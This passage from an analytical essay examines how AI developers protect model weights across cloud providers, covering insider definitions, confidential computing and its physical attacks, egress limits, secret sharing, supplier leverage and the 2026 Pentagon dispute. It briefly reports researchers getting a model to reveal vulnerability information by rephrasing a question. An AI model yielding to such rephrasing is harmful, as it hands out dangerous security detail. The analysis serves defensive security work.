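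This concession meant that the standard does require protection against most data-centre staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they are not authorised to use the weights and so are not sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic had that protection, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have it. Another participant argued that Amazon designs its machines so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, but Habryka believed that someone with unlimited access to the hardware could still read it.

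Habryka had the better case on the wording. Anthropic said in explaining the May change that "the relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not much affect the risk, which is hard to reconcile with a group that includes other companies' staff. The policy also dealt with partners' environments separately, and required Anthropic to document how models there would meet the standard. But whether Anthropic was doing what it had promised depended on controls that neither side could describe in public.

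Both readings give a developer reason to be wary of adding providers. On Karnofsky's original reading, each new provider added people whom the security standard did not try to stop, while on Habryka's it added people whom Anthropic had promised to stop but might not be able to.

Another commenter noted that the exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders, since a standard that isn't designed to stop an insider may not stop a hacker who has taken over that insider's account.

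### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, did not settle who counts as an insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, uses the word without defining it and does not mention cloud providers' staff. No changelog entry since the rewrite mentions insiders.

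The new text refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees, but these could just be contractors. Elsewhere it counts AI systems as insiders. Both passages concern much more capable models, which could automate most AI research. The first also comes from a set of industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

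One of these recommendations bears directly on Habryka's scenario. It is that developers of such models protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers not subject to a credible safety regime for the whole industry. Companies under such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so Anthropic could leave Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, off its list of likely thieves. The exemption would make less sense for a spy or a disloyal engineer at either company, since such people don't answer to the regime.

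For its existing models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it had under ASL-3, and it now describes them in regular risk reports instead of specifying them in the policy. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on the security of model weights. The policy also makes a senior employee responsible for checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. But Anthropic has removed the list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams, along with the promise that Habryka accused it of breaking. The policy no longer contains a standard that outsiders can use to judge whether the weights are safe from a provider's staff.

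## Keeping a provider from reading the weights it runs

The objection to adding providers would be much weaker if a provider could run a model without being able to read its weights. Suppose each provider has the 2 per cent yearly risk of theft used earlier, and a safeguard stops nine out of ten thefts. Five providers would then have a combined yearly risk of 1.0 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent, half the risk of one unprotected provider. If only four of the five have the safeguard, the combined risk is 2.8 per cent, mostly from the unprotected provider.

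### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encrypting the weights on the provider's disks and network does not protect them while the model runs, because AI chips (accelerators) work on decrypted weights. Clouds usually rent virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but run on a host machine that the provider controls. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, notes that the host can examine a virtual machine's memory.

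Homomorphic encryption is a way to calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, judged it too immature for frontier-sized models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the developer can only try to restrict where.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data from a machine's owner while the machine is processing it. It depends on attestation, a signed statement from a chip of what hardware and software it is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) introduced the joint paper and outlined how the company might protect Claude this way. The process has five steps:

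1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file with the provider. A separate key server holds the key.
2. The provider's machine starts a small program in an isolated environment. The hardware closes off this program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, which is the software that runs the virtual machines. It also disables debugging tools that could read the memory.
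3. A security chip computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software as it loads. It signs the hashes together with a new public key, whose private half stays inside the isolated environment.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it back. The provider's network carries this message, but only the isolated program can read it.
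5. The program decrypts the weights, loads them into the accelerator and runs the model. It releases the answers but never the weights.

In Anthropic's version, the isolated program is a small "loader" in its own virtual machine. Most of the software that serves Claude changes often, so it runs outside that machine and has no access to decrypted weights. The loader accepts only code that Anthropic's build system has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed it. An intruder could therefore take over the rest of the serving software and still not reach the weights.

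The design offered much less protection against the provider itself. Not all accelerators supported confidential computing in 2025, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not well established. Anthropic said that until this changed, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisors. A disloyal employee of a provider would probably start an attack from one of these.

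The developer also has to choose where to put the key server. The provider's own key service is the most convenient, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but the provider could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the developer's account there could also change who may use the key. The developer can avoid both problems by running its own key server, possibly on another cloud, although building one securely is difficult. At RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, the key has to stay inside the isolated environment.

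Putting the key server at a second cloud is one of the few ways adding a provider makes theft harder. Someone who copies the encrypted weights from the first cloud still needs a key from the second. This doesn't help once the first cloud's machines are running the model, because the decrypted weights are then in their memory.

### What Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips support

Isolating the main processor protects little if an attacker can read the accelerator's memory. Some accelerators have isolation built in, while others have to be attached to a protected environment on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the second approach "not airtight" because the data may cross to the accelerator unencrypted.

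Nvidia has gone furthest with built-in protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, says that Nvidia's H100, which shipped with confidential computing in 2023, was the first GPU to have it. The H100 blocks access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents, and it does not support confidential computing for large training runs. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which matters because a frontier model is spread over many of them. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia, and StorageReview reports that it encrypts every connection inside the rack. Anthropic has ordered Vera Rubin capacity from Nscale.

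Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a Google service that runs Gemini models on hardened TPUs, which accept only attested software and don't let administrators log in. Google says the hardened platform is comparable to a typical isolated environment and that the hardware has supported it since the sixth generation, Trillium. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) examined the platform as part of a 100-person-day review. But Google built the service to keep users' data from its own staff, and an internal Google system verifies the servers, so Anthropic would need a way to check the TPUs from outside Google.

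Google's cloud customers probably cannot yet keep Google from reading the weights they run on its TPUs. According to elsiejang1, a Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing in the accelerator. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced Google Cloud's latest confidential computing products in June 2026, and every accelerator it named was Nvidia's. Google may still offer more to a customer as large as Anthropic under a private contract.

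Amazon relies on its Nitro System, a combination of custom hardware and a very small hypervisor. AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon aimed to make its operators unable to access customers' AI data, including model weights. Wilson (2026), an Amazon engineer, writes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that nobody can log in to the host machines or read customers' memory, including on machines with AI accelerators. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023, and Amazon has written the restriction into its service terms. Amazon added attestation for ordinary virtual machines in 2025. In 2026 it introduced a component that isolates virtual machines from one another, backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof.

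The proof is unusually strong evidence about the software, but it doesn't cover someone who opens the server. elsiejang1 found no sign in public documents that Trainium has built-in protection equivalent to Nvidia's. Amazon also designs the chip, builds the isolation system and runs the data centre, so a customer has to trust one company for all three. With Nvidia GPUs, different companies usually make the chip and operate the machine.

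Anthropic's mix of chips therefore protects its weights unevenly, and a thief can look for the copy on the chip with the weakest isolation. Anthropic could keep its most sensitive models on the best-protected chips, but it would then have fewer chips to run them on.

Lugani and Narjala describe how Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing users' requests privately, to the data centres of its competitor Google. The system uses Intel's isolation technology, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Google's security chip and open-source host software that the two companies developed jointly. Apple mainly wants to protect its users' data, but the same methods can protect weights. Nvidia also promotes a design for running frontier developers' models on machines that the developers' customers control.

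### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to a server. Battering RAM read protected memory on Intel machines and got AMD machines to pass attestation with altered software. WireTap recovered the key that an Intel server used to sign its attestations. TEE.fail recovered such keys from newer Intel servers and used them to make unprotected work appear to run under Nvidia's GPU protection. It also extracted a program's own signing key from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server.

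Intel and AMD replied that they do not guarantee their designs will stop physical attacks. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, because a provider's technicians have physical access to the servers as part of their job. A forged attestation could also cause a key server to release the key to a machine the attacker controls. The developer therefore needs to know where each machine is and who can touch it, even if the attestation looks valid.

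The attacks had been partly anticipated. RAND had made protection against physical attacks a condition of SL4 in 2024 and noted that GPUs lacked it, according to elsiejang1. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed physical attacks and stolen signing keys among the risks in June 2025.

Confidential computing still makes theft harder for a provider insider. Without it, an administrator might copy the weights remotely with a few commands. Unless thieves find a software flaw, confidential computing forces them to have physical access to the machine and the right skills and equipment, which rules out most of the provider's staff. It does much less against the scenario that worried Habryka, in which a cloud company's executive sends an espionage team into the company's own data centre.

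### Depending on a few chip makers

A developer that uses confidential computing has to trust the chipmakers, which at most clouds include Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Google Cloud disclosed a vulnerability in the firmware of Intel's isolation technology in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's in April. Other providers that use either technology may have to fix the same flaw.

Chip makers also help check the attestations. In Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the developer's system can send evidence from a GPU to a service run by Nvidia, which confirms that the GPU is genuine. Google now lets customers of one of its confidential computing products have Intel check the attestations. This is better than a cloud company vouching for its own machines, but a compromise at the chip maker could defeat the protection at every provider.

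As with other shared flaws, adding a fifth provider that uses the same chips increases this risk only slightly, but switching to another cloud that uses them does not remove it.

### What confidential computing does not cover

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic applies only to running a finished model. If the developer trains the model outside an isolated environment, the weights are unencrypted during training, and a careless backup can expose them despite all the later protection. The developer must therefore trust a provider that hosts training more than one that only serves the model.

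The developer must also keep its list of approved software current. When it finds a flaw in its loader, it must withdraw approval of the old version on every key server, because attackers could otherwise run that version and exploit the flaw. If each cloud has its own key server, a developer using five clouds must make this change five times and could miss one.

Confidential computing also does nothing for availability. NVIDIA acknowledges that a provider can still refuse to start a customer's work or shut it down.

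### Limiting how fast data can leave

If an intruder reaches the decrypted weights, the developer can still slow the theft with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A low enough limit makes two terabytes of weights take weeks to copy out, though it would not noticeably delay something as small as a password. RAND also expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor.

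A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. But a thief with access to three providers can shorten this by taking a different third of the file from each.

| Limit at each provider | Whole file from one provider | A third of the file from each of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
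| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 15 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 6.2 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 62 days |

The developer therefore has to set one cap for all its providers together. If three providers split a total of 10 megabits a second equally, each could send only about 3.3. The developer also has to combine their traffic records, since each provider sees only its own share, which may look too small to raise an alarm.

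A thief could shrink the file before sending it by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two. Engineers often do this to make a model much cheaper to run, though it also makes the model somewhat less accurate. The smaller file would be 0.5 terabytes. At 10 megabits a second through each provider, sending it would take 4.6 days with one provider and a day and a half with three.

A cap this low also makes it hard to serve customers. At about six bytes a word, 10 megabits a second carries roughly 200,000 words a second, enough for about 4,000 people receiving 50 words a second each. Claude and ChatGPT have millions of users. A serving site therefore needs a higher cap or a reliable way to separate answers from other traffic. Low caps are more practical for training and research, but the developer still has to get each finished model to its other providers. It can open a faster connection,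 which an attacker might also use, or carry the weights on encrypted drives.

The cap only delays the theft, so the developer has to notice it before it is complete. The US State Department took about a month to discover the 2023 intrusion into its email, longer than the 18.5 days in the example. An insider at the provider may also be able to lift a cap that the provider's own network enforces, or physically remove a drive. Egress limits therefore work better against a remote hacker than against someone inside the data centre.

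Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the company's egress controls "preliminary". Anthropic hoped eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. Setting limits had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, in case that became necessary.

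### Splitting a secret across providers

A developer can also divide a secret so that no single provider holds enough to reconstruct it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this, called secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the first provider the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13), and the third (3, 16).

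Any two of these points determine the line, and the secret is the value of *y* where the line crosses *x* = 0. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so a provider with only one point cannot tell which secret is right. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the secret.

If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of breaching each of three providers and needs to breach any two, the chance of success is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 per cent. Splitting can also improve availability, because the developer can recover the secret while one provider is down. The table combines this risk of theft with the earlier example's 5 per cent chance that a provider is down.

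| Arrangement | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that the developer cannot get the data at a critical moment |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy at one provider | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Full copy at each of three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Shares at three, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| Shares at three, all three needed | 0.0008% | 14.3% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming independent failures and break-ins.*

Requiring two shares out of three is better than using a single provider on both counts, but flaws the providers have in common reduce the benefit. If a tenth of each provider's 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw that would expose all three at once, the chance of theft rises from 0.12 to about 0.30 per cent.

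DepSky, a storage system that Alysson Bessani and colleagues presented in 2011, applied this idea to commercial clouds. A Shamir share is as large as the secret, so sharing a two-terabyte file among four providers would take eight terabytes. DepSky instead encrypts the file, splits the encrypted version into coded pieces, any two of which can rebuild it, and uses secret sharing only for the short key. With four clouds, each stores a piece about half the size of the file and one share of the key. In tests, DepSky was available more often than the individual clouds, and storage cost roughly twice as much as on a single cloud.

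Jens-Matthias Bohli and co-authors (2013) compared four ways of using several clouds for security. A company can run the same application on each cloud and compare the results, put different layers of a system (such as the program and its database) on different clouds, divide the program's logic, or divide the data. They concluded that no single method was best for every security and legal need. For model weights, running the same application on each cloud helps detect tampering but requires a full copy of the weights on each one, while dividing the data protects against theft.

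Splitting a secret into shares works well for encryption keys and stored checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A key is a few dozen bytes long, so a program can fetch two shares and combine them in a fraction of a second. A developer needs an old checkpoint only occasionally and can wait for the shares to arrive. In both cases, the machine that combines the shares holds the whole secret, so the developer has to guard it closely, ideally with confidential computing.

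Splitting a model's weights among providers doesn't suit training or serving, because the providers would have to exchange data constantly. The links between their data centres are much slower than those between chips in a cluster, and an outage at any one provider would stop the work. Cryptographic methods let companies compute jointly without revealing their shares, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. A developer can split the key to its weights among several providers, but any provider that runs the whole model still has all the decrypted weights in its machines' memory.

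## Whether more suppliers means less coercive leverage

Coercive leverage is a security question because a cloud provider that could shut a developer down might demand a copy of the model's weights, access to unreleased research, or weaker limits on what customers can do with the model. No cloud provider is publicly known to have threatened a developer to get its weights. The clearest public demand for weaker safeguards came in 2026 from the US Defense Department, whose threats against Anthropic extended to the company's dealings with its cloud providers.

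Suppliers have four main levers, and adding suppliers affects each one differently.

| Lever | What the supplier can do | Effect of adding suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and price | Withhold chips or charge more for them | Weakens the lever if the others have free chips |
| Contractual vetoes | Block a new cloud, product or deal | None until the contract changes; the supplier may even be able to veto the addition |
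| Access to information | Learn the developer's prices, plans or methods, or receive its models under licence | More companies gain access |
| Control of sales | Raise its fees, or steer customers towards a rival model | Weakens the lever if customers are willing to switch |

### What gives a supplier a hold

A supplier's leverage depends on what the developer would lose before it could replace the supplier, compared with what the supplier would lose by carrying out its threat.

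Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computing capacity and rents 20 from each of five suppliers. One supplier threatens to leave, and the other four have no free chips. The developer would need nine months to replace the 20 units and would lose $50 million in profit per missing unit each month, or $9 billion in total. The supplier would lose only $600 million if it charges $30 million per unit a month and finds a new tenant within a month.

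| Developer's suppliers and needs | Units missing if one supplier leaves | Developer's loss over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier of 100 units; needs 100 | 100 | $45 billion |
| Five suppliers of 20 units; needs 100 | 20 | $9 billion |
| Five suppliers of 20 units; needs 90 | 10 | $4.5 billion |
| Five suppliers of 20 units; needs 80 | 0 | None |

*Illustrative figures.*

If a developer moves from one supplier to five equal ones, the capacity that any one supplier can threaten to withdraw falls by four fifths. But a supplier that provides 20 per cent still has strong leverage when the developer has no spare capacity. Five companies can also now make that threat, and the developer has to worry about the most hostile of them.

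A chip shortage makes the imbalance worse, because the developer takes longer to find replacements and the supplier finds a new customer sooner. In a glut, the developer would have more leverage than the supplier. The example leaves out the supplier's reputation, which may matter more to a large cloud company than a month's rent. If the company coerced one customer, others would have reason to leave.

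### OpenAI and Microsoft

While Microsoft was its exclusive provider, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to use another cloud. In October 2024, The New York Times reported complaints from OpenAI employees that Microsoft did not give them enough computing power.

Microsoft's position mattered most in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and gave Microsoft almost no warning. Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and the company offered jobs to his OpenAI colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him. Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft had the rights to continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared.

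Microsoft is not known to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing, and the employees' loyalty to Altman was probably the main reason the board reinstated him. But Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to resign believable, because Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. A second cloud provider could have kept ChatGPT running if Microsoft had turned hostile, but it would not have stopped the staff from leaving or ended Microsoft's licence.

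Under the looser terms of January 2025, OpenAI could go elsewhere only for capacity that Microsoft chose not to supply. Microsoft also kept other forms of leverage. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its business arm that year. Its planned purchase of Windsurf, a coding start-up, fell through in July, reportedly in part because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would have covered Windsurf's too.

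The two companies settled the restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and received a stake of about 27 per cent. OpenAI still had to offer its API, which lets other companies' software call its models, only through Microsoft's cloud, except for US national security customers.

Microsoft also kept extensive rights to OpenAI's technology:

- Its rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032. They include models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.
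- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.
- The agreement does not count model weights and architecture as research, and Microsoft kept its rights to those as well.

In 2026 OpenAI became free to sell its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier* points out that companies already using those clouds no longer have to go through Microsoft, and that OpenAI has more places to run a model when demand jumps. This weakened Microsoft's control of sales and removed one of its vetoes.

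OpenAI gained much of this freedom by negotiating with Microsoft, giving it a large stake and committing to buy more of its services in exchange. Having other suppliers probably helped OpenAI bargain. But adding suppliers doesn't undo a licence that OpenAI granted when it depended on one company. Microsoft already has a contractual right to OpenAI's weights, so it doesn't need to threaten OpenAI to get them.

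### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to obtain the companies' internal documents.

The staff found all four levers in these partnerships, though not every agreement had all four. The cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue, consultation rights, and some control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The cloud companies also received technical and financial information that outsiders could not get.

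The report warned that the partnerships could make it more expensive for developers to switch providers, and could give the cloud companies an advantage over rivals who lacked this information. The staff presented these as possible harms, and were concerned with competition rather than theft. They studied the agreements before OpenAI and Anthropic signed with most of their present suppliers, so their findings on exclusivity are the most out of date. Their findings on information still matter, because a cloud company still has what it learned after the developer hires another one.

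### Anthropic's partners and rivals

Anthropic has never depended on one cloud provider as heavily as OpenAI did on Microsoft, but each of its three largest providers has several kinds of leverage over it. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls Amazon, Google and Microsoft "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times. It also acknowledges there that these roles can give suppliers incentives that differ from its own, as Observer reported.

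The three clouds' control of Anthropic's sales has grown quickly, from 11 per cent of revenue in 2023 to nearly half now. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including the clouds, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Its prospectus warns that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", so companies with competing models can see what Anthropic charges.

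NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity. A provider could therefore put pressure on Anthropic without cancelling anything, for example by making Claude harder to find in its marketplace or giving its own researchers the newest chips first. Anthropic also competes with these companies for chips in the wider market. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that many of its competitors for computing have "significantly greater financial resources than us".

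Selling through three clouds gives Anthropic some protection. If Amazon treated Claude badly, customers could buy it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, and Amazon would lose its fees. But this works only if customers are willing to move, and it doesn't protect the pricing information, which now reaches three competitors.

The suppliers' investments give them less control than their size suggests. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent, though either company can waive its own cap. Even a larger stake wouldn't bring control. Amazon's shares have no votes, and it has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer, according to Mint. Google's shares are also non-voting, and a single share held for the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

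Suppliers can also attach conditions to future investment. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and is much shorter of chips than of cash, so these conditions give Amazon less leverage than they would over a company that needed the money.

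Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, would also lose a great deal by crippling the company, though it might still press for better terms. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic.

### A competitor that can cancel on 90 days' notice

SpaceX and Anthropic can each cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice. The agreements could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had described the original deal in May as "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", in a post quoted in Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*.

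Musk also has a history of hostility towards Anthropic. In February 2026, three months before the deal became public, he called its AI "misanthropic and evil". His company could also use the chips for Grok.

But cancelling its deal with Anthropic would hurt SpaceX badly unless it could quickly find another tenant at a similar price. IBTimes UK reported that one customer accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified that customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Barchart.

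In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated online, claiming that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. According to Infobae, neither company has reported giving notice.

The SpaceX agreements show that a contract that is easy to leave can increase a supplier's leverage as well as reduce it. Anthropic can leave SpaceX much more cheaply than it can leave Amazon or Google, but SpaceX can also threaten to leave at short notice. A long contract that binds both sides protects the developer from that threat but is expensive to abandon. Ideally, a developer could leave at short notice while its supplier had to give long notice, but it is unlikely to get these terms when chips are scarce.

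### When one government puts pressure on every supplier

Having many suppliers helps least when one government has power over all of them. Anthropic came close to this situation in its 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department.

The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from partnering with the department or anyone affiliated with the department. He also said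 the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, so the department was using its choice of suppliers as leverage. Roytburg reported that by June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider.

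After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the US military could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had all invested in Anthropic and supplied the military, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. The lawyer Charlie Bullock said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* that barring Anthropic from working with military contractors would be "a death blow" to its business.

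More suppliers of the same kind would not have protected Anthropic, because Google and SpaceX also work for the military. A foreign cloud provider might have been outside the ban, but it would probably still have needed chips from Nvidia or another American company.

### How Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded

Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept Claude available to their civilian customers but stopped offering it for defence work, and all three had announced this within about a week of the ban. Google said the designation did not prevent civilian use, according to Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban*. Amazon helped its defence customers move to "alternatives running on AWS", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Amazon could therefore keep their computing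 business while Anthropic lost them as customers.

Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court. It told the judge that Anthropic's products were a "foundational layer" of what it sold to the military, and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*. It also complained that the department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but given contractors no such period, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft backs Anthropic in amicus brief*. Microsoft was defending its own business as well as Anthropic's. In addition, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

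None of the three cloud providers gave up military business for Anthropic's sake. In May the Pentagon signed AI contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Five of the seven supply Anthropic with computing capacity or chips.

The three clouds' response is encouraging for Anthropic, but it did not fully test their loyalty, because they could follow the narrower reading of the ban and keep both Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers. Nobody knows what they would have done if the government had forced them to choose. Having three large suppliers take the same position may have made it safer for each to keep working with Anthropic, but each also had its own money at stake.

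The courts gave Anthropic more protection than a longer list of suppliers could have. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from doing business with it. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. That law doesn't require the government to show bad intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, including its subcontracts, but doesn't stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on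 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

### The June export restrictions

In June 2026, the Commerce Department intervened more directly by barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Every cloud was still working, but the order applied to the models wherever they ran. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned investors that something similar could happen again.

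Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, may have prompted the order. Media reports summarised by Roytburg say that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this to the White House. Some reports say Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find them too. Amazon's alarm may have been sincere, but the cloud analyst David Linthicum pointed out that Amazon also competes with Anthropic and will often treat it as an enemy.

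If the reports are right, Amazon did not need to be a supplier to do this, because it tested the model after release, when any competitor could have done the same. The episode is therefore weak evidence of a cloud provider using its leverage. It does suggest that a supplier may take a dispute outside the two companies even if it has invested heavily in the developer.

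## How OpenAI and Anthropic protect models across providers

A developer can enforce its own security rules only on machines it controls. OpenAI and Anthropic give up more control in some arrangements than in others. The table compares four ways a model's weights can end up on machines another company runs.

| Arrangement | Who runs the host machines | Who controls the keys to the weights | Who sees the logs | Can the provider's staff reach the weights? |
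|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster that the developer runs on rented machines | The provider | Usually the developer, sometimes through the provider's key service | The developer sees its own programs' logs, and the provider sees the hosts' | Depends on the provider; Amazon says its operators have no technical means |
| Model sold through Amazon's Bedrock service | Amazon | Probably Amazon, which owns the accounts | Amazon, but not the developer | Amazon says nobody can sign in to its newest system, but has not explained who can reach stored copies |
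| Dedicated site | The site's operator, sometimes to the developer's specifications | Usually the developer | As for a rented cluster, unless the contract gives the developer more | Depends on the site and on private contract terms |
| Customer's own premises | Amazon, inside the customer's building | Not public | Not public | Amazon claims "zero operator access" to data; the customer's staff are also near the machines |

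Amazon's main promise is that AWS operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in several core services, including those that rent out machines and store encryption keys. This clearly covers Claude's weights when Anthropic rents machines and runs Claude on them, because Anthropic is the customer and the weights are its data. The promise doesn't clearly cover the weights on Bedrock. If a bank buys Claude there, the bank is the customer, and the protected data are its questions and Claude's answers.

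At a dedicated site, such as those planned under Anthropic Direct, the developer can write security rules into the specifications before construction starts. But other companies will still employ the technicians.

### Models that a cloud runs and sells

Amazon runs the models it sells on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon keeps a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock is available. After the developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the model's inference and training software into those accounts. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer has no access to them.

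This arrangement keeps customers' conversations away from Anthropic, which many customers want. It also prevents Anthropic from seeing Bedrock's logs. If someone copied Claude's weights from one of these accounts, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from Amazon, much as Microsoft's customers on cheaper plans depended on Microsoft in 2023.

Amazon also receives the developer's training software, presumably so that customers can adapt a model to their own data. Bedrock's accounts may therefore hold some of the developer's know-how as well as the weights.

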